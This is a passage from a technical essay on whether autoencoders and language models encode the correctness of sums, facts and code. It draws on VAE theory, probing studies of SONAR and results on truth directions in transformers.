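The encoder must also predict the decoder's output to determine when to send a correction. Training both halves together makes this possible, but the encoder then has to repeat much of the decoder's calculation. If it can't, the safe option is again to copy every answer.

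### Why an autoregressive decoder predicts for itself

Once an autoregressive decoder that can add has written "37 + 45 =", the answer costs only 0.62 bits on average without any help from the code. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, explain why such a decoder can make a code redundant. Their argument concerns variational autoencoders, whose loss includes a penalty for the information in the code:

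average of [−log₂ p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the loss from reconstructing a text x from its code z. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is here the number of bits needed to send a code drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z | x) to a receiver who knows only the general distribution p(z) in advance.

Chen and colleagues show that, averaged over the data, the total is at least

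H(data) + average KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

where p(z | x) is the distribution of codes that would exactly fit the decoder. The second part is a surcharge for an imprecise encoder. If the decoder can model the texts without the code, the network can avoid this surcharge by leaving the code empty. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed unused codes on difficulties in training. Chen and colleagues argue that most practical models with powerful decoders would ignore their codes even if training worked perfectly. Whatever the decoder can predict from the tokens it sees stays out of the code, and "only the remainder will be encoded".

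If the decoder can add, storing the answer separately from the problem would take 6.64 bits and save 0.62. Storing just the flag and any error would take 0.62 bits and save the same amount, so even a small overhead would make it a net loss. A variational autoencoder could therefore make full use of the relation and still leave correctness out of its code.

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, describe the full range of possibilities. They call the penalty for the code the rate R and the reconstruction loss the distortion D. The information that the code carries about the text lies between two bounds:

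H − D ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ R

With unlimited networks, the total H can be divided between R and D in any way without changing the standard loss. The modulo-100 collection has H = 13.91 bits. A code that contains the whole text has R = 13.91 and D = 0. One that contains only the problem has R = 13.29 and D = 0.62. An empty code has R = 0 and D = 13.91, because the decoder can model the distribution of texts but has no information about which text was encoded. All three codes give the same loss, but only the first contains whether every answer is correct.

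Alemi and colleagues also trained a small model on data produced by a hidden two-way choice and some noise, with 0.72 bits of information about the choice. Under the standard loss, the model matched the data distribution almost perfectly, but its code had a rate of only 0.0003 bits. When they trained the same model to reach a rate of 0.72 bits, the codes formed two clusters that closely matched the hidden choice.

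Their remedy for unused codes is to give the rate a weight β below 1. They tested it on images of handwritten digits with an autoregressive decoder. At β = 1.1, the decoder drew convincing digits unrelated to the input, such as a 3 when the input was an 8. At β = 0.1, the copies were nearly exact. At β = 1, this model's code kept the digit's identity and stroke width but not the details, and it was the only one of the twelve architectures tested to do so. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) instead proposes a design in which even an unlimited decoder always gains from using the code.

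A plain autoencoder has no rate penalty (β = 0). If its code has room, adding the correction lowers the loss by 0.62 bits, so training rewards including it. But copying the answer into the code lowers the loss by the same 0.62 bits, so the two options are equally good when there is room for either. A decoder that can add reduces the reward for storing anything about the answer from 6.64 bits to 0.62. In a tight code, corrections are then the better use of space because they are shorter.

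The decoder may learn to copy the answer instead of adding because of the order in which it learns. An untrained decoder can't add, so at first putting the answer in the code can reduce the loss by the full 6.64 bits. Once the decoder can copy the answer from the code, the loss at that position is close to zero, so there is little training signal left for learning addition. Training is different when the decoder starts as a trained language model, because it can already make predictions before it learns to read the code.

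Chen and colleagues suggest controlling what enters the code by restricting what the decoder sees. In an image, a decoder that sees only neighboring pixels can predict texture but needs the code for the shapes of objects. This would be less effective for a sum such as "37 + 45 =", because a decoder that sees only "45 =" could still get 37 from the code and calculate the answer.

### Editing SONAR's codes

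In 2025, a collaborator of Nellessen's encoded artificial sequences with SONAR and edited the codes to study how much of a text the code specifies and how much the decoder predicts. SONAR exactly reconstructed sequences of up to about 30 tokens that had the word "dog" at one position and filler tokens everywhere else. The decoder can't have predicted such sequences from the patterns of ordinary language, so the code must have specified the word and its position. This suggests that SONAR's code has enough capacity to copy short texts.

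The edits used differences between codes. Subtracting the code of "_ _ _ dog _" from that of "_ _ _ cat _" gives a vector that should change the fourth word from "dog" to "cat". Adding this vector to the code of "dog a bit dog b" changed both occurrences of "dog" and produced "cat a bit cat b". A vector computed from sequences that also had "dog" in first position changed only the fourth word.

The same method failed when the result would have been ungrammatical. An edit meant to turn "dog a bit dog b" into "dog a apple dog b" produced "dog a likes dog b". The edit removed the original verb, but the decoder replaced it with another verb instead of the noun. The decoder evidently makes predictions based on grammar, and these can override an edited code.

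The failed edit is weaker evidence about how SONAR encodes real texts. Adding two codes can produce a vector unlike any the encoder would produce, and the decoder may rely on its expectations only because that vector is ambiguous. Encoding "dog a apple dog b" directly would be a useful control. If it decodes exactly, SONAR can store the unexpected noun and the edit caused the failure. Together, the results fit a decoder that follows the code when it is clear and predicts when it is not. They don't show whether the encoder omits what the decoder could predict, and an expectation about verbs isn't evidence that the decoder can add numbers.

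### Do errors rebuild worse?

If the bottleneck is tight enough to limit what passes through and the decoder predicts right answers, wrong answers should have a higher reconstruction loss. Engineers use the same idea to detect anomalies by training an autoencoder on normal data and flagging inputs that it reconstructs poorly. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) gives the example of a network trained on handwritten digits and then given a picture of a shoe. It notes that the method can't work if the network learns to copy any input, which is why the bottleneck matters.

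A linear autoencoder for sums shows the effect exactly. Its input is three numbers, the two summands and the answer, and its training data contains only right answers to ordinary addition. All training points lie on the plane where the answer equals the sum. With a code of two numbers, the best linear autoencoder rebuilds every point on this plane perfectly and moves every other point to the nearest point on it. It turns (37, 45, 83) into (37⅓, 45⅓, 82⅔), which is a correct sum. As in the modulo-100 collection without errors, one can detect the mistake only by comparing the input with the copy. With a code of three numbers, the network can copy any input, so it can rebuild right and wrong answers equally well.

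Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that the same geometry can make anomaly detection fail. A linear autoencoder rebuilds every point on its plane perfectly, however far it is from the training data. In the example, (1,000, 2,000, 3,000) would rebuild perfectly even if training included only two-digit numbers. A detector based on reconstruction error would therefore miss this unusual input, though it would be right not to flag the answer as wrong, since 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,000.

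A nonlinear autoencoder can rebuild some anomalies well even when its bottleneck is tight. Bouman and Heskes trained one with a code of only two numbers on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. By searching the space of codes, they found an image that resembled none of these digits but had a reconstruction loss of 0.014, while the lowest loss on any training image was 8.47. Such failures depended on the digits and the random starting point, and some came and went during training. The experiments used tabular data and images, and the researchers deliberately searched for failures, so the results don't show how often an autoencoder would accurately rebuild wrong answers in text.

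The training data also matters. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders easily learned to rebuild anomalies in their training data. The collections considered here include wrong answers, so an autoencoder can learn to rebuild them, and training rewards it for doing so. Ge and colleagues, whose results are closer to the case of text, found that unfamiliar texts were rebuilt far worse than ordinary ones, but a wrong sum is much less unusual than a string of random tokens.

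A gap in reconstruction loss would be hard to use as evidence for the relational view. If the code stored every correction, the decoder could rebuild wrong answers as accurately as right ones. A large gap therefore suggests that the decoder predicts right answers and that the code omits at least some information about the exceptions. Finding no gap would be consistent with stored corrections, but also with copying.

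Adding noise to the codes could help separate these two cases. If the network relies on corrections, the noise should sometimes erase one, and "37 + 45 = 83" should tend to come back as "37 + 45 = 82". If the network copies the answer, the noise should turn "83" into various other numbers, without favoring "82". The test works best with a decoder that doesn't do its own arithmetic when the code is unclear, because a decoder that does would also restore "82" from a damaged copy.

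## When a bit about truth lowers the loss

A correctness flag uses capacity in the code, so training favors one only if it makes some other part of the text easier to predict. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that telling truth from falsehood could help a model predict the next token. They are replying to some critics of language models, who argue that a model that only estimates which words follow which others can't be sensitive to whether the words are true. Levinstein and Herrmann say this confuses the goal with the means, since an investor may care only about returns and still need accurate beliefs about companies to get them. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the objection that language models can't represent the world because their training only rewards predicting the next word.

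Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that tracking truth doesn't always help. They cite models of learning and evolution in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and others in which forming beliefs at all is a disadvantage. They therefore treat whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. Whether a correctness flag lowers the loss depends on the texts, and we can calculate the answer for one kind of text.

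### Two facts in one text

Ravfogel and colleagues start from what they call the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. For example, a text that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to claim later that the earth is flat.

Each artificial text has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are the attributes given for them, such as "Paris". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). For each text, the program that generates the data tosses a biased coin T. With probability ρ, T = 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise T = 0, and the program draws both attributes at random from the set A of all attributes.

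Suppose a next-token model has memorized every correct attribute and now has to predict y′. If it ignores T, its best prediction gives the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A| and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/|A|, where |A| is the number of attributes. When there are many attributes, the average loss is close to

H₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ |A|

where H₂(ρ) is the entropy of the coin. A model that knows T can predict y′ with certainty when T = 1 and has to guess among all attributes when T = 0. Its average loss is (1 − ρ) log₂ |A|, so knowing the truth bit saves H₂(ρ).

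This saving is a full bit when half the texts are true, 0.29 bits when 95 percent are, and 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. The model never receives T, but it can infer T from the first pair, because a randomly drawn attribute is correct with probability only 1/|A|. Tracking truth doesn't change the loss on the first attribute, so the gain comes entirely from using that attribute to predict the second.

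### How a mismatch becomes a direction

Ravfogel and colleagues analyze a transformer with a single layer. At each position, the model transforms all the tokens so far with a matrix W, averages the results, and adds that average to the current token. It then normalizes the resulting vector by dividing it by its length. W is the only part of the model that training changes.

After training, W turned a subject x into its correct attribute g(x) minus x, and an attribute y into the subject that y belongs to, minus y. The attributes g(x) and y therefore entered the average with opposite signs, as did the two subjects. If y was correct, the attributes canceled and so did the subjects, but if y was wrong, all four terms remained and made the vector longer.

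Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalization, no linear classifier can separate true from false pairs at the token y. This is because the vectors for France with Paris and Italy with Rome have the same sum as those for France with Rome and Italy with Paris. A code that stores a one-bit problem and its answer separately has the same obstacle.

Normalization removes the obstacle because the vector also contains a constant part that marks the token's position in the text, and dividing by a larger length makes this part smaller. If every coefficient in W is 1 and the position terms in W cancel, the vector has length √2 after a correct attribute and √3 after a wrong one. After normalization, the position marker is 0.71 in the first case and 0.58 in the second, so a linear classifier can separate the two cases with a threshold on this value.

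In this model, truth is readable, and the same rescaling makes it affect the next prediction. If the first attribute is correct, the model gives g(x′) a clearly higher probability than any other candidate for y′. If the first attribute is wrong, g(x′) is tied with g(x), the attribute the first subject should have had, and the probabilities are flatter.

### Two phases of training

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers with learnable embeddings and attention. With 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99 percent true texts, a one-layer model memorized the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches. It then gave g(x′) a probability near 1 even after a wrong first pair. A linear classifier could tell true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the model became less confident in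 g(x′) after a wrong pair.

The order makes sense because a model can't identify a wrong attribute before it has learned the right one. A higher share of true texts delayed the second phase, but it still occurred when 99.9 percent of texts were true and the truth bit saved only 0.01 bits. That small saving was enough in a model with almost nothing else left to learn. A large autoencoder that can still improve on names and common phrases may learn the truth bit much later or not at all.

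The same two phases appeared when the team trained transformers with two to nine layers on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims. By the end of training, a linear classifier could separate true from false texts almost perfectly in the final layer. The team had paired true claims with true ones and false with false, so the experiment tests how the encoding arises, not whether ordinary text has this structure.

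In Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model, the correct word was 4.55 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. Shifting the model's internal states in the direction from the average false statement to the average true one tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences.

They also followed the language model Pythia-6.9B through its training, using the intermediate versions its developers released. The table shows how often the model completed a fact correctly, how well a linear probe detected whether the preceding statements were true (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), and how much more uncertain the model was, measured by entropy, after false statements than after true ones.

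| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score | Extra uncertainty after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

In models trained on web text, the phases overlap, perhaps because new facts keep appearing throughout training. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the truth signal in Pythia built up gradually over many layers, with no sign that normalization created it. They present their mechanism as one possible way for such a signal to arise.

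*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found a similarly gradual improvement in another language model, OLMo-3 7B. The error of its truth probe fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.111 in the released base model. The layer also matters. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers mainly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, and the depth at which truth becomes readable depends on whether a statement requires only recall or several steps of reasoning. An encoder with few layers might therefore represent whether a statement of a memorized fact is true, but not whether a sum is correct.

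### Learning from true texts alone

In the simplified model, the truth direction can arise even if every training text is true. The truth bit then does not lower the loss, since H₂(1) = 0. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large training steps are enough to produce the cancellation in W, and that false texts contribute almost nothing to those steps. Their simplified models learned to separate true from false texts after training only on true ones.

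In this case, the cancellation also removes irrelevant information. The model's fixed attention mixes the first pair into the vector from which it predicts y′, although that pair is irrelevant to y′ when every text is true. Removing the pair's contribution helps prediction, because normalization then makes the useful part of the vector larger. In true texts y always equals g(x), so the model can remove what x contributed by subtracting y. When the model later receives a wrong attribute, the subtraction fails, and what remains reveals the error.

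A relation can thus become readable as a by-product, even if training doesn't reward flagging errors. If this happened in an autoencoder, a successful probe for correctness wouldn't show that the reconstruction objective had favored marking answers as correct or incorrect.

This result depends on the fixed attention, however. When Ravfogel and colleagues let the attention change and trained only on true texts, the model learned to attend only to x′. It then no longer had to remove the first pair, and no truth direction appeared. Their analysis of the training steps explains why the direction is absent in this case, but not why it appears with trainable attention once some texts are false.

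An autoencoder can't ignore the first pair, because it has to reconstruct that pair. SONAR also averages its token vectors into one, much as the fixed attention does in the simplified model. But cancellation removes information about the subject and the attribute, which an encoder normally has to preserve. The encoder can lose some of this information if one part of the text determines another, as in a collection of correct sums. So an autoencoder trained only on right answers might still give a wrong answer a distinctive code, instead of mapping it to the code of the right one. This is a conjecture, because the simplified model never had to reconstruct its input.

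### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence that falsehoods occur together in *MAVEN-Fact* (2024), a dataset in which annotators judged whether the events mentioned in a text took place. They kept the 71,274 events with a definite judgment, which came from 2,913 news articles. Annotators had marked 2.09 percent of these events as certainly false. If these labels were independent, two events from the same article would both be marked certainly false with probability 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

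The hypothesis is about whether claims are true, but the *MAVEN-Fact* label that Ravfogel and colleagues count as false means "definite non-occurrence". Even an accurate report that an army didn't attack a town would contain an event with this label. The figures therefore show that reports of things that didn't happen cluster within articles, which is little evidence about whether false claims do.

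Even taken at face value, the clustering would provide a very weak incentive. Knowing whether one event is labeled "false" saves about 0.0003 bits in predicting another event's label. If all events in an article shared the same label, knowing one would save 0.146 bits, almost 500 times as much.

False claims may cluster more strongly than this, since some websites specialize in conspiracy theories and others check their facts. The drop in Llama's probabilities after false sentences fits that idea, but it could also come from a general tendency to continue any pattern in the preceding text.

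### From next-token prediction to reconstruction

Ravfogel and colleagues studied next-token prediction, so applying their analysis to autoencoders is an inference. The two objectives differ in when information about an answer becomes useful. When a next-token model reads "83" at the end of "37 + 45 = 83", it has already made its prediction for that position. If the text ends there, the model has no more tokens to predict, so judging whether "83" is correct would not lower the loss.

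An encoder also reads "83", but the decoder still has to write it. Information about the last or only answer in a text can therefore lower the reconstruction loss, as in the modulo-100 collection.

Research on whether language models prepare for later tokens points to the same difference. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) gives two reasons why a model's state at one token might help predict later ones. The model may compute something specifically for later use, which the paper calls pre-caching, or features that help predict the next token may also happen to help with later ones. The paper found little pre-caching in GPT-2 but a noticeable amount in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that pre-cached features in the language model Gemma 2 contributed less to predicting later tokens than features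 with a direct use.

A next-token model can usually postpone a comparison until it needs the result. In the small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues, when attention was trainable, truth was much easier to read at the second subject, just before the model predicted y′, than at the first attribute. An encoder can't postpone the comparison, because the decoder receives only the finished code. All of the encoder's computation is preparation for later tokens, so training gives it a more direct incentive than a next-token model to compute whether an answer is correct. As with any relational code, this incentive disappears if the code has room for the whole answer.

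### Several answers from one source

If two answers in a text are always both right or both wrong, one flag can mark both. When 95 percent of answers are right, the shared flag takes 0.29 bits, while two separate flags take 0.57. In the analysis by Ravfogel and colleagues, a next-token model saves exactly this difference on the second attribute. In the modulo-100 collection with random errors, specifying both answers given their problems takes 0.95 bits with a shared flag and 1.24 without one. For ten answers from the same source, separate flags take 2.86 bits, while a shared flag still takes 0.29.

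The saving shrinks quickly when the two answers are not always right or wrong together. Suppose again that 5 percent of all answers are wrong, but that a wrong first answer makes the second wrong only half the time, which is still ten times the usual rate. Encoding the correctness of both answers together then takes 0.50 bits, only 0.07 fewer than encoding each separately.

An autoencoder that treats each answer separately could mark a wrong sum in one way and a wrong capital city in another, and a probe trained on sums would then fail on capitals. If both kinds of error come from the same careless sources, one shared mark takes fewer bits than two separate ones. This favors a representation of correctness that is shared across subjects, though not necessarily one that a linear probe can read.

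An autoregressive decoder can also infer from one wrong answer that the next is probably wrong too. Once it has written "37 + 45 = 83", it can detect the error and lower the probability of the usual answer to the next problem, as the next-token models did. The code still has to mark the first answer as an exception. This takes the same number of bits as a shared flag, but the code no longer needs a part that stands for the truth of the whole text.

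### Reliable and unreliable sources

Several answers are likely to be right or wrong together if they come from the same writer. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that language models learn about truth by grouping sources into "personas". Reliable sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and a model can use these features to infer what kind of source it is reading.

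They tested the idea on artificial equations from four sources. Each operator had two interpretations, and they randomly chose one to count as true. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 could mean addition and give 5, or subtraction and give 1. In one collection, two sources used the true interpretation of every operator 80 to 100 percent of the time, and the other two used it at most 20 percent of the time. In a second collection, each source was reliable on a different set of operators, so no source was consistently truthful or untruthful.

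Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on these texts, then trained probes to predict from the equals sign whether the model's answer would be true. They trained the probes on half of the operators and tested them on the other half. The probes did better when some sources were reliable throughout. Without such sources, the results varied widely.

Systematic errors follow a rule just as strictly as correct answers do. Krestnikov found no preference for correct solutions over a single consistent false rule. The experiment with sources suggests that a network can still separate true rules from false ones if the same people tend to use the true rules. But the separation doesn't show which rules are true, because the researchers chose the true interpretations at random.

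Other probes showed that these models represented both possible answers before writing one. For each of four sources, a probe recovered the true answer at least 91 percent of the time and the false one at least 79 percent, compared with less than 48 percent for the result of an unrelated operation. The models apparently computed both answers and then picked one according to the source. A decoder that worked this way would need only one bit from the code to choose the answer, and it could use the same bit for every answer from the same source.

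Such a code might record the source rather than the relation between each problem and its answer. In the artificial equations, a token at the start names the source, and an autoencoder has to rebuild that token anyway. Since reliable sources are right about 90 percent of the time and unreliable ones about 10 percent, a probe that read only the source could judge about nine out of ten equations correctly. Ruling this out would require comparing right and wrong answers from the same source.

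Joshi and colleagues' test on a real language model has the same ambiguity. They asked Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A probe applied to the question alone predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (which combines two kinds of error) of about 65 percent. The model hadn't answered yet, so the probe can't have been checking the answer. Joshi and colleagues suggest it detected the question's style or a false assumption in it.

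Their other experiment gives stronger evidence of something shared across topics. Training Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39 to 74 percent. Training it on untruthful answers reduced that share to 10 percent. They note that superficial patterns may have helped, since many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the correct answer.

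Levinstein and Herrmann warn that a probe can pick up properties that merely coincide with truth in the data, such as being true and commonly believed, or being true and written in the style of Wikipedia. A property of the source may be another. The artificial texts of Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this problem because they name no source and have no style. The only sign that a text is false is an attribute that doesn't belong to its subject, so a classifier that succeeds on these texts must be using a trace of the relation between the two.

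## What trained sentence encoders show

If training on reconstruction makes correctness readable, a probe should detect it in the codes of a trained autoencoder. The most direct test so far is the short 2025 project on SONAR that led to the Decoder Efficiency Hypothesis. The researchers encoded correct and incorrect texts of several kinds and, for each kind, trained a logistic regression to tell correct texts from incorrect ones.

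### Correct and incorrect texts in SONAR's codes

| Kind of text | How the researchers made the incorrect items | Result on new items |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Shuffled the words of a grammatical sentence | 93% accuracy |
| Addition | Gave a random number as the sum | 76% accuracy |
| Subtraction and multiplication | Gave a random number as the result | Below chance |
| Short Python functions | Wrote functions that fail, for example by dividing by zero | 96% accuracy |
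| Random chess games | Inserted illegal moves | Weak, better with more illegal moves |
| State of the chessboard | (no incorrect items) | No better than always naming the most common outcome |

A probe's accuracy can fall below chance even when the codes contain no reversed information about correctness. This can happen if a collection contains each problem twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and only one of the two is in the training set. The two codes are nearly alike, so a probe that has memorized the training items gives the test item its twin's label, which is always wrong. A small test set can also produce a score under 50 percent by luck. In either case, the probe learned nothing about subtraction or multiplication that carried over to new problems.

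The researchers attributed the ranking to SONAR's training data as well as to compression. They said that programs and ordinary sentences were common in the training texts, sums were less common, and random chess games were absent. But a probe succeeds whenever correct and incorrect items differ in any way it can detect, so the scores can't be judged without knowing how the researchers made the incorrect items.

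### Cues other than correctness

The test on sentences has the best control, because a sentence and its shuffled version contain the same words. A code that recorded only the words would be identical for both, so 93 percent accuracy in telling them apart requires information about word order. But shuffling can leave cruder traces, such as a capital letter in the middle of the sentence or a period before the end. Shuffled sentences are also extremely improbable, so the result could come from a code that records predictability or one that records grammaticality.

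The choice of incorrect items matters in this test. An earlier version compared grammatical sentences with random text, and the two groups separated clearly in a plot of the two directions in which the codes varied most. The researchers rejected this comparison because random text differs from sentences in many ways besides grammar. When they used shuffled sentences instead, the groups no longer separated in the plot, although the logistic regression could still distinguish them.

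Programs did separate clearly in such a plot, which suggests that the valid and failing ones differed in general content. Valid functions printed "Hello World" or added an entry to a dictionary, for example, while failing ones divided by zero. A probe that recognized the greeting or a division by zero could classify most of the programs correctly without any information about whether a program runs.

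A stricter test would use pairs of functions with the same tokens. Both functions could set a to 0 and b to 5, with one printing a / b, which gives 0, and the other printing b / a, which fails. Whether a function runs would then depend only on which value the earlier lines assign to the divisor.

Length is another possible cue. Conneau and colleagues found that a classifier could sort sentences into six length groups from autoencoder codes with about 99 percent accuracy. If failing programs are typically a few tokens longer or shorter than valid ones, a probe can use that difference. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, show how to control for length, after retracting their own pilot study. They tried to predict from a sentence's code how many separate claims human annotators would find in it, a count that correlates at 0.749 with the number of tokens. Once they controlled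 for length, several rule-based methods no longer predicted the count, but a linear probe kept a correlation of 0.40 to 0.49. When two sentences had the same length, the probe picked the one with more claims 67 to 71 percent of the time.

For sums, the obvious cue is size. Suppose X and Y range from 0 to 99, so no sum exceeds 198, and the random wrong answers range from 0 to 399. Half the wrong answers are then larger than any possible sum. A probe that rejects every answer above 198 would classify 75 percent of the items correctly without using X or Y.

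Restricting the wrong answers to the range from 0 to 198 removes this cue but leaves a subtler one. If an encoder can estimate the sum only to within 50, a probe that accepts every answer inside that margin would accept all the right answers and 48 percent of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 76 percent, the same as SONAR's probe. This would still be a comparison between problem and answer, and would give the relational view some support, but such a code wouldn't distinguish "37 + 45 = 82" from "37 + 45 = 83".

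The probe's mistakes also point to a cue that only some right answers share. The right sums formed two groups along the probe's direction, and the probe classified one group as wrong. An encoder that responded to typical sizes might divide right sums this way, but there would be no reason to expect this division if the encoder checked the addition.

But size doesn't easily explain the failure on multiplication. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the possible products, they would be larger on average than the right ones, and a cutoff on size alone would reach about 68 percent accuracy. Perhaps the researchers drew the wrong answers differently, or perhaps SONAR's codes don't represent the size of larger numbers in a readable form. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used text embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search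 and comparison, on artificial financial sentences and found that the models generally struggled to capture numerical details. Most such models don't have to reproduce digits, so the finding may not extend to autoencoders.

A better test would use wrong answers that are off by 1 or 10 in either direction, because they are almost the same size as the correct ones. If accuracy stayed near 76 percent, size could no longer explain it. If accuracy fell to 50 percent, the original probe was probably detecting implausible sizes.

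A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a model's representations lack the result of a calculation. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), linear probes did poorly on three-digit arithmetic, while other probes accurately recovered the language model's output from its deeper layers. The model represented digits roughly in a circle, which a straight line fits badly. SONAR's codes may likewise contain information about products or differences that a logistic regression can't detect.

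One illegal move makes a chess game illegal, so if the encoder checked every move exactly, a probe should do about as well with one illegal move as with ten. In SONAR, each further illegal move improved the probe's performance, as would be expected if the encoder only registered how unusual the moves looked. An encoder that could check only some moves would produce the same pattern, but this is less likely because checking a move requires knowing where the pieces are, and probes for the state of the board couldn't detect even whether White still had a queen.

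The chess results may also reflect limited capacity. SONAR could exactly rebuild artificial sequences only up to about 30 tokens long, and a random chess game can be much longer. If the code had lost some of the moves, the failure is weak evidence about what a reconstruction objective encourages an encoder to store.

### What SONAR learned from

Even a well-controlled result on SONAR would be hard to attribute to reconstruction, because SONAR learned mostly from translation. Duquenne and colleagues started with NLLB 1B, a finished translation model with 24 layers in its encoder and 24 in its decoder. In the original model, the decoder could consult the encoder's output for every token. They replaced this connection with a single averaged vector and trained the model for another 100,000 steps on the loss

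L = L_MT + 0.1 × L_MSE + 0.01 × L_DAE

L_MT is the loss for writing a translation of a sentence from its code. L_MSE is the squared distance between the codes of a sentence and its translation. L_DAE is the denoising loss for rebuilding a sentence from a corrupted copy.

The term closest to a reconstruction objective has a weight of one hundredth, though the weights aren't exact shares of influence because the terms can differ in size. Denoising also does little to train the encoder to mark errors, because it favors similar codes for damaged and intact sentences.

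Duquenne and colleagues tried several losses before choosing this one. The table gives averages over 200 languages. The last column shows how often a search by code failed to find a sentence's English translation among altered sentences, such as ones with a different number or name.

| Training loss | Rebuilding the input (BLEU) | Failed searches |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6% |
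| Translation + plain reconstruction | 94.6 | 65.7% |
| Translation + 0.1 × denoising | 41.6 | 26.2% |
| Translation + 0.1 × distance | 27.2 | 14.3% |
| SONAR | 32.4 | 15.2% |

Plain reconstruction produced nearly perfect copies, but it also made the model encode different languages in different ways. The researchers found that a probe trained on English sentences could also detect shuffled sentences in other languages, and they took this as a sign that SONAR represents grammar independently of language. That may be right, but the translation and distance terms are a likelier cause than reconstruction, since both terms draw the languages together and plain reconstruction drove them apart.

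The training data also casts doubt on the idea that the high score on programs comes from shortcuts the decoder learned for valid ones. Duquenne and colleagues used the NLLB translation data, which consists of human translations, machine translations and sentence pairs matched by software. Some Python may have slipped in, but it is unlikely to be common. A decoder trained on few programs has had little opportunity to learn such shortcuts, so telltale strings are a more plausible explanation.

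A probe may find information that the decoder does not use. When Duquenne and colleagues froze SONAR's encoder and trained only the decoder further, the BLEU score for rebuilding the input rose from 32.4 to 41.7. The codes had not changed, so the original decoder had probably left some of their information unused, although part of the gain could have come from better guessing.

The variants in the table suggest a better experiment than probing the finished model: train the same encoder with different weights on plain reconstruction, then apply the same probes to each version. If representing whether a sum is right helps reconstruction, the probe for correctness should become more accurate as the weight increases, at least for texts that use the code's full capacity. If encoding the contents separately is enough for reconstruction, a heavier weight should make the numbers easier to recover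 without making correctness easier to detect.

SONAR's successor would be even less suitable for a test of reconstruction. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) describes training with hard negatives focused on numbers, which are near-miss sentences that the model must learn to distinguish from the true match. In its examples of failed searches, the model seems to have ranked sentences with matching numbers higher, even where the correct translation had converted the units. If a probe could read sums from this model's codes, the training on numbers might be the reason.

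### Trained encoders against random weights

The SONAR project didn't compare its results with those of an untrained encoder, even though probes can read many properties from a network with random weights. In a 2018 study, Conneau and colleagues trained three encoder designs on several tasks, including reconstruction, and ran the same probes on versions of each design with random weights. All versions received the same pretrained word vectors, so even the untrained encoders had some information about what words mean.

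Three of their tests measure whether altered sentences can be told from intact ones. One swaps two adjacent words, as in "What you are doing out there?" Another replaces a noun or verb with a different one, such as "ploy" with "spoonful". The third reverses the order of a sentence's two clauses, as in "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories". Half of the sentences are intact, so guessing scores 50 percent.

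Two designs use an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and updates an internal state. One takes the final state as the code, and the other takes the highest value each entry of the state reaches across the sentence (max pooling). The third design, a convolutional network, combines neighboring words over several layers. The table gives the accuracy in percent with random weights and after training as an autoencoder.

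| Encoder | Swapped words | Intruding word | Inverted clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, last state | 49.8 → 62.0 | 51.1 → 49.9 | 64.3 → 65.1 |
| LSTM, max pooling | 70.6 → 71.9 | 73.3 → 73.4 | 68.3 → 71.7 |
| Convolutional | 62.0 → 71.9 | 61.4 → 73.5 | 59.6 → 72.4 |

The effect of training depends heavily on the encoder's design. Training on reconstruction added 10 to 13 points to the convolutional encoder on every test, but almost nothing to the max-pooled LSTM on the first two. After training, the two encoders were within a point of each other. Someone who tested the max-pooled LSTM only after training might have credited reconstruction with a sensitivity the network already had.

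On the intruder test, seven of the eight max-pooled encoders scored between 73.2 and 73.6 percent, including an untrained one and those trained to translate, parse sentences or predict the next sentence. Averaging the word vectors gave 54.2 percent, so the words alone don't explain the score. Conneau and colleagues attribute it to biases in the architecture, but they couldn't say which. The untrained encoder also made unusual errors, classifying 83 percent of sentences as modified, whereas people judged 62 percent to be intact.

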